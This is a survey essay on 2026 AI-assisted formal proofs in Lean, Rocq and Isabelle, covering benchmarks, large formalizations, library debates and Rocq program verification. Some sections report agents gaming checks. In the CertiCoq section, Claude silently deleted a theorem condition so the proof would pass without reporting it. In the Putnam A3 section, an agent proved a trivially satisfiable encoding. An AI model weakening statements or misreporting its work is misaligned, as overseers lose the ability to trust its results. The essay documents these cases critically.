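    (A_nonneg : ∀ t ≥ t₀, 0 ≤ inner ℝ (A t (v t)) (v t)) :
    AntitoneOn (fun t ↦ ‖v t‖) (Ici t₀) ∧
      Tendsto (fun t ↦ t * ‖v t‖) atTop (𝓝 0) := ...
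```

Everything under the second comment follows from the assumptions of the original theorem:

- The proof defines V(x) = −S(∇f(x)). S never increases the distance between two vectors, so V is locally Lipschitz because ∇f is. The formula for S gives `V_zero`, and the equation of motion gives `v_eq`.
- If V is zero at z(s), then staying at z(s) forever solves the equation of motion. A standard theorem says that solutions for a locally Lipschitz V are unique, which gives `still`.
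- Convexity implies that ⟨∇f(z(t+h)) − ∇f(z(t)), z(t+h) − z(t)⟩ is never negative. Dividing by h² and letting h tend to zero gives `A_nonneg`.
- An earlier theorem in the paper shows that the speed has a finite integral over all time. A speed that never increases must then tend to zero, which gives `v_lim`.

The uniqueness theorem applies to every locally Lipschitz V, and the friction equation is a particular case. The paper's proof checks the Lipschitz condition for this case and draws the conclusion. The Lean theorem takes both the condition and the conclusion as hypotheses, so anyone who applies it must prove them. The file contains no `sorry`, but it has the same gap as a convergence theorem with "the objective has the KL property" added as a hypothesis.

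The theorem is not vacuous, because the extra assumptions hold in the cases the paper covers. Its proof also contains a real argument, unlike the proof of the Kadec–Klee remark. A user could apply the theorem to a specific function, but would first have to prove several facts that Adly and Attouch had already proved in general.

The expert repair removes these assumptions but requires f and z to be twice continuously differentiable. By a uniqueness argument, the path never reaches the region where friction stops it, and S is smooth outside that region. The smoothness of z after the starting time therefore follows from that of f, so the repaired theorem still assumes slightly more than it needs.

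In both examples in Bai and colleagues' appendix, a statement was changed during proof construction, and one of the changes was right. Moudafi and Oliny's proof of one theorem uses "by hypothesis" that the distance between successive points tends to zero, but they never list this as an assumption. Paper2Lean added it, and the reviewers accepted the change. To use the exception to the freeze safely, an agent has to distinguish an assumption that the authors forgot to list from a fact that they proved.

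### Keeping the statement fixed during the proof

In *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026), a separate reviewer model compares every statement with the source before any proof begins. After that, the prover may add lemmas but may not change the theorem. A conventional program keeps the list of unfinished proofs, gives them to the prover one at a time and records failed attempts.

The program's value depended on the model. On two short papers, Kimi K2.6 finished both within 2,000 calls with the full system, but ran out of calls without the list. GPT-5.5 finished in every setup, and the full system mainly helped limit its token use. Fixing the statement works only if the reviewer is right, and a similar check in Paper2Lean had let the Kadec–Klee remark through.

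### Training for meaning: AIProver

A system can also learn to write better statements. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral's open model Leanstral 1.5 while rewriting the program around it. They worked with single theorems and their proofs rather than whole papers.

The training reward depends mostly on whether the statement is right. A complete proof of an unrelated theorem earns 0.30, the right statement with an unfinished proof earns 0.50, and a full solution earns at least 0.90. To decide whether two statements match, a program tries to prove each from the other in Lean. This test can wrongly match two easy statements, because Lean can prove each without using the other. For example, it would match 3 + 0 = 3 with "n + 0 = n for every n". Jana and colleagues added a check for such cases.

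Between rounds of training, a coding agent edits the program that runs the model, using the scores and error reports of earlier versions, including rejected ones. The final program blocks further library searches if the model uses up its search allowance without writing a theorem. When the model stops, the program compiles the file and returns any errors. It also tests whether Lean's standard tactics can prove the statement unaided, and if they can, it sends the model back to the original text. This test would very probably have flagged the Kadec–Klee remark, but not the friction theorem, whose proof is nontrivial.

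The evaluation used 771 theorems with proofs. A language model had translated 700 of them into English from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and the other 71 came from a logic textbook. Each system had four attempts per theorem, and two language models judged whether the statements matched. In the table, a correct solution has the right statement and a complete proof.

| System | Compiles | Correct |
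|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 in the starting program | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| Leanstral 1.5 in an evolved program | 84.4% | 22.6% |
| AIProver (further training and evolution) | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

Changing only the program mostly helped the model write code that compiles, and training then raised the share of correct solutions. Even so, AIProver was correct on little more than a third of the theorems, though it produced a file that compiled for nearly all of them.

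In the last row, Claude Code plans the work and judges the statements, while AIProver writes the Lean code. The jump from 41.9% overstates AIProver's contribution, because Claude Code had no Lean checker in the baseline. Numina-Lean-Agent, an existing set of Lean tools, already raised the score to 72.5%. With OpenAI's Codex as the planner, AIProver's lead over Numina-Lean-Agent was larger, 62.4% to 44.5%.

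### A theory spread over many books: FormaTheoria

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the groups from which every finite group is built, and its proof fills hundreds of papers and books by about a hundred mathematicians. *FORMATHEORIA* (2026) describes a system aimed at formalizing this proof. In about seven months, Nie, Zhang and colleagues completed several major components, including the Feit–Thompson theorem that every finite group of odd order is solvable. The project had more than 994,000 lines of Lean when the proofs were first complete.

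Paper2Lean draws its dependency graph before it writes any Lean, but FormaTheoria finds dependencies as it goes. When one of its agents needs a result that is not yet in Lean, it pauses while the system finds the source and formalizes the result. People supplied three books, and the system found twelve more sources, which account for 680 of the 1,037 pages used.

Some of the proofs are too long for one agent to finish in a single attempt. When a prover reports that a goal is too hard, another agent proposes simpler lemmas that would imply it, and the prover tries those. If the prover finds that a lemma cannot be proved, the system marks it as a dead end and tries a different set of lemmas. The system stores all of this in a graph, which remains intact when the model has to summarize its conversation to save space. The longest run lasted nine days, used 3.5 billion tokens and needed 606 such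 summaries. During a proof, a program compares every existing statement with a stored copy and rejects any change.

Different books define the same object differently. The Feit–Thompson proof uses "type I" subgroups, whose definition involves complements. A complement of a normal subgroup is a subgroup that shares only the identity with it and together with it generates the whole group. One book requires a certain property of every complement, while another requires it of at least one. By the Schur–Zassenhaus theorem, any two complements here are conjugate, meaning that a symmetry of the group maps one to the other, so the two definitions are equivalent. FormaTheoria proved this equivalence as a lemma, which let it use results from both books. When it cannot connect two definitions with a proof, a separate agent may revise them, and a person handles the cases that agent cannot settle.

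Other problems were errors in the sources. Dickson's theorem lists the subgroups of PSL₂(q), a group of 2 × 2 matrices over the field with q elements. A textbook by Huppert misplaces a factor in one divisibility condition, so for q = 9 the printed list leaves out a subgroup of PSL₂(9) with six elements, the symmetries of an equilateral triangle. FormaTheoria's prover found counterexamples to the printed theorem, and people worked out the correction.

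FormaTheoria made the same kind of mistake as Paper2Lean. One translation put a theorem's conclusions among its assumptions, which made the proof trivial. The error was found when the proof of a later theorem needed the result, because applying it would have required proving the conclusions first. An agent then compared the statement with its intended use and corrected it. Later proofs in a connected theory test earlier statements in this way, but a paper's final theorem or closing remark does not get this test unless someone applies it elsewhere.

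Nie and colleagues put this mistake on the checklist for their reviewer model, which compares each translation with its source. Of ten randomly chosen passages, six were translated correctly without a review, seven when the reviewer could only accept or reject, nine when it also gave reasons, and ten after an agent had added items to the checklist based on earlier failures. The sample is small, and the last improvement is a difference of only one translation.

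## Reports from the large formalizations of 2026

During 2026, mathematicians and companies also used general-purpose agents to formalize individual famous theorems whose proofs rest on a lot of earlier work. These projects are far larger than any benchmark task, and each required applying many general theorems to particular objects. However, the reports on them are not experiments, since nobody ran the same project twice under different conditions.

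### De Giorgi–Nash–Moser theory: from the whole space to a ball

The mathematicians Armstrong and Kempe (2026), in *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean*, describe a formal proof, finished that April, about equations of the form

−∇·(a∇u) = 0.

One example is steady heat flow, where u(x) is the temperature at x and the matrix a(x) describes how well the material conducts heat there. De Giorgi and Nash independently proved in the 1950s that u is continuous even if a jumps from point to point, as long as the conductivity stays between two positive bounds. As recently as 2025, the mathematician Moritz Doll wrote that nontrivial results about solutions of such equations were out of reach in Lean.

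Language models did much of the formalization. Armstrong and Kempe wrote detailed proof plans for the models, stepped in whenever the work stalled, and checked the final statements. They give no figures for hours or cost.

One step shows what it takes to apply a general theorem that Mathlib already has. In three dimensions, the Gagliardo–Nirenberg–Sobolev inequality is

‖v‖₆ ≤ C‖∇v‖₂,

where ‖v‖ₚ is the p-th root of the integral of |v|ᵖ. Mathlib proves it for smooth functions on the whole space that vanish outside a bounded region. Armstrong and Kempe needed a version for functions on a ball, with only weak derivatives, which integration by parts defines. On the ball, the inequality as it stands is false, because the constant function v = 1 has zero gradient but a positive norm.

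The standard remedy is to subtract from u its average over the ball, which gives a function w, and to extend w to the whole space. Setting w to zero outside the ball would create a jump at the edge, and the extended function would no longer have a usable weak derivative. Armstrong and Kempe reflect w across the unit sphere instead. For 1 < |x| < 2, the extension is in essence

Ew(x) = χ(x) · w(x/|x|²),

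where χ falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The map x ↦ x/|x|² leaves every point of the sphere where it is, so the two pieces fit together. Then

‖w‖₆ ≤ ‖Ew‖₆ ≤ C‖∇(Ew)‖₂ ≤ C′(‖w‖₂ + ‖∇w‖₂) ≤ C″‖∇u‖₂,

with the norms of u and w taken over the ball and those of Ew over the whole space. Only the second inequality comes from Mathlib, and even there one must first approximate Ew by smooth functions. The third needs a proof that the extension preserves weak derivatives, which became one of the longest parts of the supporting library. The last is Poincaré's inequality on the ball, which they also had to prove. On paper, an author would cite the whole chain as "the Sobolev–Poincaré inequality". The library of Sobolev spaces (spaces of functions with weak derivatives) has about 20,000 lines.

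The definition of a solution also has to be applied to a particular object. A function u is a subsolution if ∫∇φ·a∇u ≤ 0 for every nonnegative test function φ that has weak derivatives and vanishes at the edge of the ball. The proof chooses φ = η²v, where v = max(u − k, 0) for some level k and η is a smooth function that vanishes near the edge. This gives

∫η²∇v·a∇v ≤ −2∫ηv∇η·a∇v,

which bounds the gradient of v in terms of v itself. A textbook inserts φ and moves on. In Lean, someone has to prove that φ is a legitimate test function, and for that Armstrong and Kempe needed a chain rule for weak derivatives and a lemma that ∇v equals ∇u where u > k and is zero elsewhere.

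Some of the difficulty was unrelated to the mathematics. Mathlib treats functions that agree almost everywhere as one object, and converting between these objects and ordinary functions triggered chains of type-class lookups that could exceed Lean's limits. Armstrong and Kempe wrote their own tools for ordinary functions to avoid the conversion.

### Fermat's Last Theorem: general theorems for a single curve

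Between August 7 and 17, 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers for n > 2. Anthropic reports that the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. They ran on an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and generated about six billion output tokens. Anthropic does not say how much this cost. Buzzard, who has about £1 million over five years for his own formalization of a more modern proof, wonders in Xena's *FLT* (2026) whether Anthropic spent more.

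People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics or Lean. During the run they occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking for one theorem to be finished soon. The agents followed a published exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, and they adapted 106 of their files from Buzzard's project and an earlier formalization of a special case, both led by humans.

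Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, helped build. Prove2Me stores every statement in a dependency graph, keeps statements and proofs in separate files, and includes a description in words with each statement so that agents can find and reuse it.

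The proof is a long exercise in applying general theorems to one object. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for a prime p, one can form the Frey curve,

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Ribet's theorem, applied to this curve, produces a modular form (a highly symmetric function of a complex variable) of a kind that does not exist, which is a contradiction. Checking that the theorem applies requires two other results that are at least as famous. Wiles proved that the curve itself comes from a modular form, and work of Mazur implies that a certain symmetry action on the curve's points of order p does not break into smaller pieces.

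The agents proved these theorems only in the cases used in the argument. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from the fourth day of how much time this can save. One step required a prime q whose exponent in the curve's discriminant, a number computed from its equation, is not a multiple of p. An agent had stated a lemma providing such a prime for every semistable curve, a broad class, and estimated that the proof would take a few days. Another agent noticed that the general proof requires Ribet's theorem itself, which was expected to take months under the plan. For the Frey curve, the discriminant is (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so the exponent of 2 is 2pm − 8, where m is the exponent of 2 in abc. Since p is at least 5, it does not divide 8, so q = 2 works.

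Agents also reviewed one another's statements, usually before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several that were false. One reviewer approved a false lemma, which concluded that two maps F and G are equal if r·F = r·G, where r· means adding a point to itself r times. This holds for the maps in question if they respect addition of points, but the lemma did not assume this. If P is a nonzero point with r·P = 0, then G and G + P are different maps, but r·G = r·(G + P). Another agent found the mistake about an hour and a half before the whole proof was finished.

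The special versions cannot weaken the final theorem, because its statement matches the one in Mathlib and both Lean's kernel and a separately written kernel accepted the proof. Buzzard compiled the code and confirmed this. He reports that the new argument covers only p ≥ 17 and that the earlier formalization covers the smaller primes.

### The Poincaré conjecture: reviewed milestones

In 2002 and 2003, Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, that any closed three-dimensional space in which every loop can shrink to a point is equivalent to the three-dimensional sphere. His proof uses Ricci flow to gradually change the geometry of a space according to its curvature, and cuts the space where the flow breaks down.

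*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of cost and human work. Three engineers and a group of mathematicians, mostly in Beijing, started in May by having AI formalize background material from textbooks. This produced about 500,000 lines, but progress was slow and the code disappointed them. In September they started again, with a plan of 90 milestones drawn from a monograph by Morgan and Tian. Each milestone was a Lean statement and the definitions it needed. Mathematicians reviewed these statements before or while the agents proved them.

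The main formalization then took slightly more than two weeks. It cost about $25,000, of which $20,000 paid for AI subscriptions and $5,000 for servers. GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Fable 5.1 helped check statements and diagnose problems. The result had 3.2 million lines, which the team cut to 2.8 million by removing code that the final theorem doesn't use.

About 48% of the code is background theory, by GPT-6 Astra's own classification. The largest example that Zhang and colleagues give is a theorem that lets one do calculus on any closed three-dimensional space. Morgan and Tian cite it in an opening footnote, but in Lean it takes about 650,000 lines, including supporting theory.

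Some of the hardest moments came when a general theorem did not quite apply. One curvature estimate needed a limit of a sequence of spaces, and the project already had a compactness theorem that produces such limits. But that theorem requires complete spaces, and the estimate concerned local pieces. An open disc, for example, is not complete because a sequence of points can run toward its rim without reaching a limit inside it. The agents appeared to be failing at a routine use of the theorem. A mathematician recognized that the completeness condition did not hold, described the local version of the compactness argument and supplied references, which allowed the agents to build that version.

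In another case the general statement lacked an assumption. It compared two loops using an annulus, a ring-shaped surface that joins them, but the draft assumed only that the loops wind equally often around an auxiliary circle. This does not guarantee that such an annulus exists. The corrected milestone takes the annulus as an input, so every later application has to construct one.

The level of generality can also differ between related results. For one estimate, the mathematicians needed only the three-dimensional case and restricted the statement to it. They kept a related lemma in all dimensions, because its proof is by induction on the dimension.

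Zhang and colleagues credit the milestones for much of the speed, and the comparison with their first attempt partly supports this. But the second attempt also had months of preparation and presumably stronger models, so the effect of the milestones alone is unknown.

### Armstrong: "very easy"

Six months after the De Giorgi–Nash–Moser project, Armstrong (2026) reported in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that he and his collaborators had formalized several results in two to three weeks. Three of the results concern the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

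| Result | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem (Navier–Stokes) | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Escauriaza–Seregin–Šverák and Ladyzhenskaya–Prodi–Serrin theorems (Navier–Stokes) | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (Navier–Stokes) | 1–2 days | 87,000 |
| Paper by Armstrong and Vicol on diffusion, 145 pages | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
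| Paper by Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher on materials with fine-scale variation | not given | 381,000 |

Two more of his papers were about to appear, both fully formalized, one with over a million lines.

He holds that the method is now routine, that anyone can copy it, and that colleagues are wrong to take his enthusiasm for false modesty. He therefore published the instruction files he gives his agents. The method requires a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, preferably both, and a computer with enough processors and memory to run many copies of Lean.

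The work starts with a folder of written sources. Armstrong recommends several accounts of the same theorem, because some proofs are much easier to formalize than others. An agent running Claude Opus 5.5 directs the project. It has another agent find the most convenient proof, has that choice audited, and requests a written outline. A user who already has a decent paper can skip these steps. The directing agent then makes a dependency graph and assigns its parts to up to twelve cheaper agents. Armstrong estimates that GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest, gets about 80% of its work right, and stronger models repair the rest.

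Armstrong puts the main theorems and key lemmas into Lean early and then freezes them. Zhang and colleagues also froze their milestones, and Paper2Lean froze its statements.

Other evidence supports Armstrong's claim. In three days, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude plans and the Prove2Me platform to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes.

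However, "easy" formalizations still require expert attention. Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher (2026), in *Homogenization at a polynomial scale in high contrast*, describe their formalization, the last in the table, as the work of AI agents under their close supervision. They also list where the Lean version is narrower than the paper. It proves one estimate only when a term f in the equation is zero, and another only for cubes, while the paper allows much more general regions. *Coarse ellipticity and De Giorgi-Nash-Moser theory in the optimal range* (2026) also reports where its formal version is narrower. That version fixes one parameter at the value used in the main estimates, and states two auxiliary results for convex regions, which include every region to which the paper applies them. As with the Frey curve, proving only the needed case saves work, but the next user may not be able to apply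 the theorem.

### What case reports leave out

Failed formalizations can go unpublished. The reports by Anthropic and by Zhang and colleagues both describe failed starts, but only in projects that eventually succeeded, so they give no success rate. AutoformBench, which counted every run, included 59 theorems that none of its nine models could prove.

The people involved are also unusually well qualified. Armstrong works on the equations in his list and wrote some of the papers, so he can quickly tell whether an outline is sound or a frozen statement is wrong. When an AI system failed to prove the Hopf–Rinow theorem, a basic result of geometry, a mathematician on Zhang's team reorganized the proof to make it clearer, and the system then finished it. A user who could not do that might have concluded that the system could not prove the theorem. Famous theorems also have careful expositions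 refined over decades, which new papers lack.

The figures are hard to compare. Subscription prices may not reflect what the computing costs the companies, and Armstrong's hours do not separate the agents' running time from his own working time. Lines of code vary even more, from about 1,900 per page for his 145-page paper to about 270 for Paper2Lean's corpus, although much of Paper2Lean's supporting theory is in a separate library.

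### One-off proofs and shared libraries

A formal theorem can be applied to a new object only if it is general enough to cover that object and its definitions match. The Fermat code meets neither requirement. Two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib, and Claude quoted the project's own warning against citing its versions of Ribet's or Mazur's theorem as formalizations of the general results. The code also defines some properties of a curve as properties of one chosen equation, although the same curve can have many equations. For example, y² = x³ + 64 becomes y² = x³ + 1 if one replaces x by 4x and y by 8y and divides by 64. Someone using the other equation must first prove that the property carries over.

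The agents did not reuse their own work well either. According to Claude's assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. After an update to Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair.

Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, concedes that building on this code would be difficult and concludes that mathematicians should formalize all known mathematics in one coordinated project. He supports a proposal by the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman, who estimates that it would take about 10 billion lines. In Asher's version, the library would define each concept once, prove each result once and link each formal statement to its written source. His best argument is the work this would save. The unit distance result has, besides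 its 1.2-million-line proof, one of only about 33,000 lines, which assumes two theorems from class field theory, a branch of number theory. Without a shared library, every project that needs the same background has to write the extra code again. The mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, also wants everything in Mathlib "sooner rather than later", mainly because errors in good journals have made him trust a compiled proof at least as much as strict peer review.

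Avigad and colleagues, several of them leading contributors to Lean's libraries, share the goal of a comprehensive library but worry about the rush to build it. Because almost nobody doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, they think the value of a formal proof lies in what others can do with it, and they expect Anthropic's code to see little further use. They also cite sphere packing, where a team of mathematicians was already formalizing the 8-dimensional case when Math Inc. produced its own AI-written proof. The team tried to clean up that code, found that this took more effort than it saved, and started over, still with a lot of help from AI. "A lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all", they write, because it can use up money and credit that would otherwise go to careful work.

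Neither side wants a pile of unconnected proofs, so they agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. They disagree about whether a library of usable quality can be built as fast as agents now write code. Asher treats this largely as an engineering problem that calls for faster builds, better search and central coordination. Avigad and colleagues think that much of a library's value comes from revising concepts until they suit many uses, and that this takes human judgment. The Fermat run supports them on this point, because its agents had an incentive to finish the proof but not to generalize.

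A possible reply, found in neither essay, is that duplication wastes little besides computing time if agents can rebuild background theory in days. The sphere-packing team's decision to discard code and rewrite it with AI shows how little work rewriting now takes. But a rebuilt definition may again fit only one project, and people must check its meaning each time.

A well-designed formal proof can soon prove useful by making a result easier to revise. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recalls that the project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture proved a bound of 2K¹². Someone then noticed that changing one constant from 1/9 to 1/8 would improve the exponent to 11. Updating the formal proof was apparently quite easy, because Lean shows exactly which steps a change breaks.

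The 2026 projects provide some evidence of reuse on a larger scale. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton-Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Qin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate proof, finished in September. Both Poincaré teams adapted parts of Armstrong and Kempe's code, which defines weak derivatives on any open region, not just on the ball in the main theorem. In October, *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture* (Liao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to a theorem that describes all closed, oriented three-dimensional spaces.

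The extension shows which parts of a proof carry over. In the Poincaré proof, Qin and colleagues track the width W of each component, roughly the area of the discs needed to sweep it out. Between cuts, it satisfies

W′ ≤ −2π + 3W/(4(t + c))

for some constant c > 0. Dividing W by (t + c)^(3/4) gives a quantity that by time t has fallen by at least 8π((t + c)^(1/4) − c^(1/4)). This grows without limit while W cannot be negative, so every component must vanish by a fixed time. The theorem assumes that all loops shrink to a point, and without that assumption it is false. A flat three-dimensional torus has no curvature, so Ricci flow leaves it unchanged forever. Liao and colleagues could not apply the theorem to general spaces and had to analyze the flow at arbitrarily late times. They could reuse the tools beneath it, including the existence of the flow for a short time, the curvature estimates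 and the method of cutting, because these do not depend on how loops behave.

Most of this reuse involved copying and adapting selected files, with credit to the source, rather than importing a maintained library. Armstrong's later projects come closer to a shared library. The papers on homogenization and coarse ellipticity both build on a library called CoarseGraining. Both also restate their main theorems using only Mathlib's definitions, with Lean proofs connecting the restated versions to the project's own, so later users can apply the theorems without learning the project's definitions.

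## Rocq and Isabelle

Nearly all the results described so far come from Lean. Rocq and Isabelle users also apply general theorems to particular objects, but they record the connection differently. A small example shows which parts of the work depend on the proof assistant.

### One fact about monoids, applied to lists

A monoid is a set with an associative operation and a neutral element e, so that e·x = x and x·e = x for every x. If some u in a monoid satisfies u·x = x for every x, then u = e, because u = u·e = e. Lists form a monoid under joining, with the empty list as e. The empty list is therefore the only list that one can put in front of every list without changing it. Here are the general fact and the instance declaration for lists in Lean:

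```lean
class Mon (M : Type) where
  op : M → M → M
  e : M
  assoc : ∀ x y z, op (op x y) z = op x (op y z)
  left_id : ∀ x, op e x = x
  right_id : ∀ x, op x e = x

theorem Mon.unit_unique {M : Type} [Mon M] (u : M)
    (h : ∀ x, op u x = x) : u = e :=
  (right_id u).symm.trans (h e)

instance {α : Type} : Mon (List α) where
  op := (· ++ ·)
  e := []
  assoc := List.append_assoc
  left_id := List.nil_append
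  right_id := List.append_nil
```

In Isabelle, the usual tool is a locale. Ballarin's *Tutorial to Locales and Locale Interpretation* describes locales as Isabelle's approach to parametric theories. A locale is a named context with parameters (`fixes`) and assumptions (`assumes`), and a theorem proved inside it holds for all parameters that meet the assumptions.

```isabelle
locale mon =
  fixes f :: "'a ⇒ 'a ⇒ 'a" and e :: 'a
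  assumes assoc: "f (f x y) z = f x (f y z)"
    and left_id: "f e x = x"
    and right_id: "f x e = x"
begin

theorem unit_unique:
  assumes "⋀x. f u x = x"
  shows "u = e"
  by (metis assms right_id)

end

interpretation app: mon "(@)" "[]"
  by unfold_locales auto
```

The `interpretation` command supplies particular parameters, here the joining operation `@` and the empty list. `unfold_locales` turns the locale's assumptions into three goals about lists, and `auto` proves them. Every theorem in the locale is then available for lists under the prefix `app`, including `app.unit_unique`.

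Rocq has type classes that work much like Lean's:

```coq
Class Mon (M : Type) := {
  op : M -> M -> M;
  e : M;
  assoc : forall x y z, op x (op y z) = op (op x y) z;
  left_id : forall x, op e x = x;
  right_id : forall x, op x e = x }.
```

Theorem unit_unique {M : Type} `{Mon M} (u : M) :
  (forall x, op u x = x) -> u = e.
Proof. intros h. rewrite <- (right_id u). apply h. Qed.

Instance list_mon (A : Type) : Mon (list A) := {
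  op := @app A;  e := nil;  assoc := @app_assoc A;
  left_id := @app_nil_l A;  right_id := @app_nil_r A }.
```

Rocq's standard library states associativity in the opposite direction from Lean's, so the class here does too. If it used Lean's direction, the author would have to reverse the lemma `app_assoc` before using it.

Rocq also offers canonical structures, which the Mathematical Components library (MathComp) uses heavily. Here the set is itself a field of the record:

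```coq
Structure monoid := Monoid {
  sort : Type;
  op : sort -> sort -> sort;
  (* e and the three laws, as before *) }.
```

Canonical list_monoid (A : Type) :=
  Monoid (list A) (@app A) nil (@app_assoc A) (@app_nil_l A) (@app_nil_r A).
```

To apply a theorem about monoids to a list of numbers, Rocq has to find a monoid whose `sort` is `list nat`. The `Canonical` line registers `list_monoid nat` as that monoid, and Rocq finds it while matching types, without a separate search for instances.

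All four versions require proofs of the same three equations, but they differ in how the system then finds the structure. Lean and both Rocq mechanisms look it up from the type, so a type should have only one structure of each kind. To give lists a second structure with joining reversed, users usually make a copy of the type with a new name, as Mathlib does to separate Euclidean vectors from plain tuples. In Isabelle, a second `interpretation` with another prefix is enough, but the user has to write it and use the right prefix.

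Isabelle also has type classes, which Paulson (2022), in *Type classes versus locales*, calls a special case of locales. Type classes describe whole types, so they are awkward for a structure on a subset, such as the lists of even length. Lean can turn the subset into a type of its own. Isabelle authors often make the subset a parameter of the locale instead. They must then also prove, when interpreting the locale, that joining two lists of even length gives a list of even length.

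### Program verification in Rocq

Much of the language-model work in Rocq concerns the correctness of software. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) tested five models on 187 theorems from hs-to-coq, which translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and 579 from Verdi, a framework for verifying distributed systems. Each model had one attempt per theorem, without feedback from Rocq. In the full-context setting, the prompt contained the preceding part of the file and the definitions and lemmas from elsewhere that the original proof uses.

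| Model | hs-to-coq, full context | hs-to-coq, no context | Verdi, full context | Verdi, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5% | 16.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 25.7% | 30.6% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 51.9% | 27.8% | 29.7% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 45.5% | 31.0% | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.9% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 6.9% |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose developers specialized it for Lean, did about as well as the general-purpose models, so some of its skill carried over.

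One of the theorems shows that if types a and b satisfy the law `EqExact`, so does the type of pairs with components in a and b. The law requires Haskell's test `x == y` to return true exactly when x and y are equal. The test on pairs compares the first components, then the second, and returns true if both match. The theorem is written as an instance declaration, so Rocq can use it to derive the law for pairs of pairs automatically.

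The original proof considers whether each test returns true or false, then converts each result into a statement about equality. DeepSeek-R1 found a shorter proof that starts by applying the law for the components. This directly gives either x₁ = x₂ or x₁ ≠ x₂ for the first components, and likewise for the second. A single line then finishes all four cases. R1's input included the preceding part of the file, where this kind of case split appeared only once. CoqHammer, a conventional automatic prover for Rocq, could not prove the theorem.

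Both projects are public, so the models may have seen the original proofs in training. In Verdi, some of the longer generated proofs were identical to the originals, though R1's proof for pairs was not. Among the odd failures, GPT-4o-mini once repeated the same rewriting command until its answer ended.

### A compiler proof and a weakened theorem

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a much larger task. CertiCoq is a compiler, largely verified in Rocq, that translates Rocq programs into C. One of its steps has two versions. Human experts had spent several months proving the first version correct. The second converts programs to A-normal form, which gives every intermediate result a name, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x) in f(y)". Paraskevopoulou asked Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, to prove the second version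 correct, using the first proof as a template.

Claude first tried to complete an abandoned human proof of about 1,200 lines and stalled. It then started from scratch and finished in about 96 hours, with occasional guidance. Its proof has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the human proof of the first form.

The original plan included a theorem that the compiled program runs forever whenever the source program does. The standard method gives each program a supply of fuel, which limits the number of steps it can take. One proves that whenever the source program runs out with fuel n, the compiled program runs out with some fuel m ≥ n. A source program that runs forever runs out of fuel for every n, so the compiled program must run out with arbitrarily large amounts of fuel.

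This method fails here because compiled programs can take fewer steps. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and two after compilation. With fuel 2, the source program runs out, but the compiled one finishes with any fuel of 2 or more. When Claude reached this obstacle, it deleted the condition m ≥ n without reporting the change and chose m = 0. Rocq accepted the proof, but the new statement implies nothing about programs that run forever, because any program runs out of fuel if it has none.

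The change was discovered during the proof of the top-level theorem. Claude also produced the two-step counterexample and explained the obstacle in a comment, but could not repair the argument. The finished proof covers only programs that terminate.

Claude made other mistakes that Rocq's checks did expose. It assumed that two variables could never coincide, and the proof failed in the case where they do. Paraskevopoulou had to point out that its first version of the main theorem was too narrow for the induction, because the theorem must hold for whatever code follows the compiled expression. Surprisingly, Claude struggled most with the file closest to the template. It copied the old proof wholesale and fixed the errors one at a time, and Paraskevopoulou finished the proof by changing two commands by hand.

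### Agents in Rocq

Other experiments in 2026 gave agents better access to Rocq. Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) report in *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* that Claude Opus 4.6 proved 10 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition. Another agent built on Claude had solved all 12 in Lean. The Rocq run used about 1.9 billion tokens, which cost an estimated $1,760.

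One of the ten proofs, for Problem A3, was initially worthless. In A3, a player with no legal move loses, but the formal version allowed strategies that sometimes give no move. The agent proved that the second player wins by using the strategy "never move", which trivially satisfied the conditions. It spent about nine hours trying to prove a stricter version before concluding that the encoding was flawed. The team then pointed it to a different Lean formalization, in which a player must produce a legal move, and the agent translated that version into Rocq and proved it in about an hour.

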